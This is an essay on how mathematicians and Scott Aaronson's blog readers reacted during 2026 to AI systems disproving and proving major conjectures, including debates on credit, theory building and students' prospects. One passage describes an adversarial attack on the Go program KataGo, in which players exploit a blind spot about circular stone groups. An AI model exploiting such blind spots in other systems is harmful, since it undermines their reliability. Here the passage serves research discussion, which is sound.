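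Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the two responses. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that no single person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. In his view, it need not be a fault if an AI proof takes many mathematicians to interpret. The classification supports his point about the length of proofs but is less helpful on credit, because the people who proved it could explain their own parts.

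Others wanted to do more than sign a declaration. AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), posted on 12 September, announced a new organisation open to anyone. Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and can also promise to avoid AI in their core mathematical work. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) counted 1,008 members on 21 October, of whom 654 did not use AI in their research.

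The required promises are narrower than the association's name suggests. The second promise would still allow the sum-product paper, despite its lemma from GPT-5.5 Pro, because people wrote the text. Jacob Tsimerman, who took a job at OpenAI in July, could not make the first promise. Neither promise addresses Wood's problem, because a person can write up a chatbot's idea in their own words and still not know where the idea came from. The association has a working group on journal policies, which could propose rules for this.

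AHM's complaint about publicity resembles Harris's. On its website, the association says that the AI industry chose mathematics to advertise its products, regardless of the consequences for the discipline. The day after OpenAI released its hundreds of papers on 6 October, AHM (2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", denied that it advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

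The statement also accused OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, had begun its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. On the same day, Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had released the results on this group's recommendation. Both accounts may be right, since people who oppose such tests could still want a company to publish results it already has.

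In his post, Aaronson described the release very differently. He called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history and listed results he was eager to study, including an answer to a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The association had written that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". That may be true of the release as a whole, but people publish open problems hoping someone will solve them, and Aaronson was glad to have this answer.

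He agreed with part of the criticism, though, writing that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz then spent most of her time for several weeks on the Unique Games proof, working with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had made the conjecture. By 30 October she had given two talks on it. In her abstract, reprinted in Planet Musings (2026), she identifies the main innovation as a new way of constructing a code and mentions other ingredients that are interesting in themselves. So at least one of the papers advanced the subject, contrary to the association's statement. But experts had to do much of the scholarly work after OpenAI had published, without being asked whether they had time.

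By then, access to AI tools had become a sharper issue. In a post that Planet Musings also carries, the physicist Matt Strassler complained that some scientists were getting these tools through personal connections, which divided researchers into "haves and have-nots". He was writing mainly about physics, but the same thing can happen in mathematics whenever the best model is private. A rule requiring authors to disclose their use of AI would reveal this advantage but not remove it.

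In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to draw up recommendations on publishing, open-source tools, formal proofs and work with AI companies. The organisers, who included Larry Guth, urged mathematics departments to immediately adopt some of the suggestions on reviewing and hiring, but admitted that this might mean more work for faculty at first. Departments can ignore these suggestions, mathematicians can ignore the Leiden recommendations, and the association's promises bind only its members.

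Theoretical computer scientists were still collecting opinions in December. Aaronson asks readers to fill out a survey on how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should change now that machines can prove theorems better than people. The request is in his introduction to a guest post, Braverman (2026), *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*.

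## Scott Aaronson and his readers on what is left for human mathematicians

In May Aaronson only raised the possibility that machines prove theorems better than people, but by December he took it for granted. One reader quoted the title of his 27 May post, "Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance", and asked him to stop "this kind of hype". That complaint is a little unfair, because the title included "possibly" and Aaronson wrote that he did not know how things would turn out.

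Aaronson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, heard about the disproof from graduate students who came to his office roughly an hour after the news broke. They were "morose" and wondered whether it might soon be over for young scientists and mathematicians like themselves. He didn't know whether they were right, but felt he should report their reaction truthfully.

Aaronson had some ties to those involved. Lijie Chen had been his student, and he worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. He has since criticised the company in public, and he told a suspicious reader that he had no investments in AI companies or contracts with them.

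Aaronson's post first credited GPT-5.5 Pro with the disproof. He corrected it after the mathematician Ben Green pointed out the mistake in a comment, but a repost preserves the original version. The mistake mattered because anyone could pay to use GPT-5.5 Pro. If it had produced the disproof, Aaronson's students would already have had access to the model that had made them gloomy.

### Concessions and fears

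Aaronson conceded to sceptics that nobody was hearing about the problems the model had failed to solve, though he added that people don't publicise their failures either. Like Bloom, he cited the general belief in the conjecture and discrete geometers' lack of number theory as reasons people had not found the disproof. He allowed that AI was perhaps "merely" picking "medium-hanging fruits" that people had missed for accidental reasons, but stressed that this might be true only "right now".

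One of those discrete geometers, who signed himself Dániel, replied that he had wasted quite some time on the problem, all of it looking for a counterexample, because a proof seemed hopeless. He suspected that others had done the same. He agreed that he never had a chance, since his algebra wasn't good enough. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the shortage of number theory mattered more than most people who offered explanations in May assumed, and that the general belief in the conjecture mattered less.

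Aaronson feared that progress would keep accelerating, and compared it to a rollercoaster that had just gone over the top. He did not know whether to hope or dread that AI would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Human mathematicians might then be left, at most, to decide which questions interest them and to understand the answers AI models give.

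In a later comment he qualified this, saying he could imagine an AI that settles P versus NP and proves the Riemann hypothesis, but found it much harder to imagine one for which no natural open problem is too hard. If some problems stayed too hard for AI, mathematics would remain unfinished, but people might still have nothing to do, since those problems would probably be too hard for them too.

He also allowed that AI might soon reach a limit, joking that the models might lack the quantum effects in brain cells that Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff think are essential to consciousness. Some of his readers suggested a more serious possible limit, using an example from the game of Go. KataGo, probably the strongest Go program, plays far better than any person, but in 2023 researchers found that it misjudges certain circular groups of stones. An amateur can learn to beat it by building them.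 After nine rounds of retraining, the program still lost about 4 percent of its games to the latest version of the attack, compared with about 80 percent at first.

Aaronson had not known this, and replied that if people had tried hard to fix the program and failed, "maybe there really is a deep limitation of AI here". But the limitation would probably matter less in mathematics, where there is no opponent to steer a model towards its blind spot, as a Go player can in every game. The model would still fail on some problems, but a proof checker such as Lean would catch its false proofs.

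The post ends with an appeal to Chris Olah, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how AI models work internally. Olah had just spoken at the ceremony for Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. Aaronson hoped that Olah would understand AIs "well enough to cause them to be nice" if they were soon to share the earth with him and could prove the Riemann hypothesis after 30 seconds of thought. A reader told him not to leave everything to Olah's team. Aaronson answered that he had been running a group on the theory of AI alignment for a year, but that its members were complexity theorists with no particular advantage at looking inside models.

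### Puzzles and theories

The post drew 222 comments, and Aaronson complained that people looking for ways to belittle the result dominated the discussion. One factual objection came from a reader called Ryan, who cited Cal Newport's claim, repeated by Gary Marcus, that mathematicians had dug the counterexample out of a long transcript. Daniel Litt replied that this was false and that, as he understood it, the model had recognised that it had a proof and had written it up in a perfectly understandable form.

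An anonymous reader accepted the proof but doubted OpenAI's claim that a machine had found it, and wanted independent researchers to run controlled tests. Aaronson joked that this was like refusing to credit Andrew Wiles with Fermat's Last Theorem until surgeons had dissected his brain. The comparison is not quite fair, since the reader's doubt was about who had produced the proof, and companies do have a motive to exaggerate. Another reader, Joshua Zelinsky, gave the better answer that if people had secretly found the proof, they would also have had to fake 125 pages of a model's working, including its failed attempts.

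The more interesting objections were about what kind of mathematics the model had done. Several readers saw Erdős's problems as isolated puzzles and thought the deepest mathematics consists of building theories. Their example was Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s around very general concepts, so that difficult problems would become almost routine in the right framework. One reader wrote that solving a problem in combinatorics is not the same as inventing perfectoid spaces or condensed mathematics, two recent frameworks of this kind.

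Mathematicians were having this argument long before language models existed. Gowers described the two cultures in an essay in 2000 and defended the problem solvers. In *Not the critic who counts*, Aaronson defended Gowers against a website called "Stop Timothy Gowers!!!". Its author, Nikolai Ivanov, had long used the pseudonym "owl / sowa", and the reader who complained of hype in May signed himself "Not Owl Sowa". Ryan also recommended the website and denied that Gowers was a serious mathematician.

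Not Owl Sowa argued that the disproof relied on theories that number theorists had been building since Gauss. He thought combinatorialists were now "paying the price" for ignoring the rest of mathematics, and that in those other fields AI would amplify people's work instead of replacing it. He is right about where the tools came from. But the model used class field theory well enough to produce a correct proof, which suggests that deep theory does little to protect a field's mathematicians from being replaced. The disproof is not evidence, though, that AI can create such theories.

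A reader called Vamsi, who works in geometric analysis, said that in his area AI was already superhuman at examples and counterexamples, and perhaps at proving short lemmas with clever tricks, but was poor at planning an overall strategy. He called it "locally great but not globally". He did not expect the weakness to last, and thought that an AI with both abilities would probably replace most mathematicians.

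In an endnote, Aaronson asked his critics to remember what AI could do four years earlier and to extrapolate at least linearly. He doubted that anyone could seriously believe major problems in algebraic geometry would stay out of AI's reach, and asked those who did what the ceiling would be and why. He predicted to one critic, Not Owl Sowa, that AI would solve significant open problems in algebraic geometry and that the critic would then argue they weren't the truly fundamental ones.

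He also described an experiment in which someone posted a Monet painting, labelled it as AI-generated and asked what made it worse than a real one. Many people explained at length what was wrong with it. The experiment shows how strongly a label can affect judgement, and some of the commenters may well have been biased against AI in the same way. That wouldn't make them wrong about theory building, because the difference between a counterexample and a new framework does not depend on who produced either.

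Aaronson returned to the subject on 2 June in *On hope*. He summarized the critics as believing that AI would never touch the truly deep and creative parts of mathematics. He told this to a leading algebraic geometer, who laughed and said that everyone has to tell themselves whatever it takes to cope. The geometer was already using language models in his research. They couldn't yet write his papers, but he expected them to improve very rapidly.

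These replies rebut anyone who said "never", but several of the critics had made weaker claims. The reader who mentioned perfectoid spaces wrote only that there had been no breakthrough in such fields "for the moment". Another, Jeremy, observed that successful AI arguments were short and came from areas with a large literature. He didn't doubt that AI would manage the long, coherent papers that theory-heavy fields need, but he asked when. Extrapolating from past progress doesn't answer that question, and Aaronson's prediction was no more specific than "the next few years".

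He also didn't explain why an AI that solves problems within a theory should be able to invent one. A reader called PeterM tried to, writing that people find new frameworks so hard to invent that the few who succeed seem extraordinary, and that mathematicians took centuries to accept imaginary numbers, which are straightforward with the right notation. If people are this weak at inventing concepts, AI might eventually gain a larger lead there than in combinatorics. This is speculation, but it does show that the objection assumes whatever people find hardest must also be hardest for machines.

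### Relevance without theorems

Other readers objected to the phrase "human relevance". Hyman Rosen, who is retired, pointed out that most people can't prove or even understand advanced theorems, and do not feel irrelevant. He said people need to matter only to themselves, their families and their neighbours. The mathematician Gil Kalai added that even before AI, it may have been an illusion to equate human relevance with achievements that last for the ages. Orr Shalit said that anything worth doing before AI overtakes people will still be worth doing afterwards, and that if improving some exponent no longer seems worthwhile, perhaps it never was.

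The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with Aaronson about where the technology was going, wrote that relevance is in the eye of the beholder and that the beholders will still be human. Aaronson replied that his children would always be relevant to him, but asked whether his students would be relevant to employers.

That question separates two things his title had combined. Rosen and Kalai are right that a person's worth never depended on theorems, whatever AI proves. But this is little help to a doctoral student who needs a job, since universities may decide they need fewer researchers. Aaronson worried about both his students' prospects and the future of mathematics as a human endeavor, and his readers had better answers about the future of mathematics than about the students.

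### The calmer forecasts

Others expected a more gradual change. Melissa Lee thought conceptual leaps still had to come from people. Kai Williams, who writes for the newsletter Understanding AI, predicted a period in which people and AI would complement each other. OpenAI went further in its announcement and claimed that human expertise would become more valuable.

Events over the following weeks supported Williams, beginning with the disproof of the sum-product conjecture. The mathematician David Speyer wrote to Aaronson that very smart people who learn from AI output could evidently still make valuable contributions, so the last days of human relevance "might last a little longer". In June Aaronson reported a result by five researchers on matching, the problem of pairing off two groups of people so that everyone gets a willing partner. They showed that many processors working in parallel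 can do this extremely fast without using random numbers, which had been an open question since the 1980s. Aaronson did not mention any help from AI in obtaining the result.

In August, calm was still reasonable. The post on Schneier on Security denied that mathematics was ending and described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", at least in the short term. That month Anthropic published a paper on the distribution of prime numbers by an unreleased version of Claude. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the paper a major advance on primes but said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved".

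### Two tests

By then AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture in algebraic geometry. It concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse of the same kind, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

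Levent Alpöge's counterexample of 19 July shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. It is easy to check by calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Terence Tao noted that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

Aaronson had allowed a few years for his prediction about algebraic geometry to come true, but it took less than two months. The second half, about excuses, is harder to judge because the excuse would be partly justified here. The conjecture was an important and very old problem in the field, but the answer is a single formula, not a long paper or a new framework. The result fits Vamsi's description of AI as superhuman at counterexamples, but it doesn't settle Jeremy's question about long papers.

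The Riemann hypothesis is a better test, and one of the critics, Not Owl Sowa, had chosen it himself. He thought AI could very likely outperform people on some kinds of problem, but saw a "huge gap" between that and solving the Riemann hypothesis or Grothendieck's standard conjectures. The two are related because Grothendieck hoped to use the standard conjectures to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis that André Weil had proposed for equations over finite number systems. Pierre Deligne proved that version in a different way in the 1970s, but he used the theory that Grothendieck had built. Many mathematicians therefore expected that a proof of the original hypothesis would also need a great new theory.

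At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He answered that you couldn't be sure of such things any more. The next morning he woke to the news of Alpöge's proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that by the following day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several different proof checkers. He thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code ever written by people.

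The proof closes the gap that Not Owl Sowa described, at least for the first of his examples. It also refutes the idea that AI can manage only short arguments, and a proof of this length probably has an overall strategy. For proving theorems, the view on Schneier on Security, which was qualified with "at least in the short-term", held for about three months. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember this as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest human mental activity.

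Yates, a mathematician, also suggests that it may be mathematics' "Move 37", a move the program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that Go players at first found baffling and later learned from. In May, one of Aaronson's sceptical readers had written that he was still waiting for such a move in mathematics. The comparison fits the shock, but mathematicians have had little chance yet to learn from the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

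For the same reason, the proof can't yet settle the dispute about theory building. It may contain the great new theory that people expected, or it may be an enormous calculation with no theory in it. It can't yet settle Lee's claim about conceptual leaps either, because someone would have to understand the proof to say whether it makes one.

Aaronson's forecast has been more accurate than the calmer ones, since much of mathematicians' work is now understanding the answers. Dana Moshkovitz lectured in Austin on 4 November about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and nearly 200 people attended in person or online. She spoke for three hours without reaching the part that shows why the construction works. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, writes that he has to update his talk on AI and mathematics, "Are We Cooked?", every time he gives it.

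OpenAI's claim about expertise is half right. Very few people could have given Moshkovitz's lecture, and in that sense her expertise is worth more than before. But the company had an obvious interest in reassuring experts, and a skill can become more important while fewer people make a living from it. Williams's period of complementary work has not ended, since Alpöge worked with Claude rather than just waiting for an answer, but the collaboration has become much less equal, at least in finding proofs.

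### Students in May and in October

The mood in May depended a good deal on how closely people had worked on the problem. Johnson described a "head-spinning month" that had put mathematics on the defensive, but most mathematicians had never worked on unit distances and could admire the disproof with some detachment. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing and complexity theory, had found the Erdős results cool and had not heard of the Jacobian conjecture before its disproof. Then OpenAI's ten results of August included one on a question he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. He wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen 2026) that this batch "hits home in a way the previous announcements did not".

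The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* compared the feeling to how writers would feel if a language model won the Nobel Prize in Literature, but added that some mathematicians felt the exact opposite. By October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results from most areas of mathematics, few people could still expect the news to be only about other fields. Reactions ranged from delight to the Association for Human Mathematics' call to stop working with OpenAI.

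In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove one of Aaronson's own conjectures. He and Andris Ambainis had conjectured in 2009 that if the value of a polynomial in many yes-or-no variables varies noticeably, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. This implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson felt satisfied at having been right, awestruck, disappointed that people hadn't proved it first, and tired of results that nobody had time to digest. He thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture in a few more years.

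He was "both proud and sorry" to report that some graduate students had built their whole research programmes around it. In May the students in his office had been worried about the future in general, but these students had lost the specific problem they were working on. Their proofs of special cases are still correct, but a general theorem now covers those cases, so a student who needs an original result for a thesis has to find another question that an AI won't answer first.

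On 26 October students again came to Aaronson's office, with the news that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about a problem called 3SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis is that no method can avoid exponential growth. The model's algorithm takes roughly e^(n/√(log n)) steps, which is still hopelessly slow for large n, and the result leaves P versus NP open. Aaronson mentioned it at the end of a post about podcasts, as one more course in an "endless buffet", and this time said nothing about the students' mood.

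Losing thesis problems could also undermine the role he expected mathematicians to keep. Moshkovitz can explain the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture because she worked on the conjecture for years and knew where earlier attempts had got stuck. Yuen's years on his problem produced some of the work he is proudest of and let him see at once how much the AI result mattered. People usually learn to interpret hard mathematics by trying to do it. If students stop spending years on open problems, it isn't clear who will be able to explain the answers in 20 years, unless AI systems become much better at explaining than they were in October.

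Jacob Tsimerman expected something more drastic even before he left for OpenAI. *Candidate for melancholy quotation of the year* (2026), a message to a linguists' mailing list, quotes his interview in the August *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He said AI would make being a mathematician "not a profession anymore", and that this would not be unique to mathematics. Like the algebraic geometer Aaronson consulted, he thought a lot of his colleagues' confidence about the limits of AI was "cope". After November, it is difficult to disagree with him on that last point. Whether the profession disappears also depends on what universities want to pay for, and teaching is a large part of that.

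Aaronson's own source of hope in June was an open letter, which he praised in *On hope*. In it, more than 1,250 University of California professors asked for the return of mathematics tests in admissions to science and engineering degrees. At the San Diego campus, the number of new students whose mathematics was below high-school level had risen nearly thirtyfold in five years. The letter is not about the unit distance problem, but people who can't do school mathematics will not be able to interpret an AI's proofs either.

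In the autumn Aaronson began teaching a course on the theory of AI alignment, the problem he had half-jokingly left to Olah in May. The field has no standard textbook, so he runs the course like a humanities seminar, where a student presents a reading and the class argues about it. He had never taught a course on a subject that saw so many major developments during the semester.
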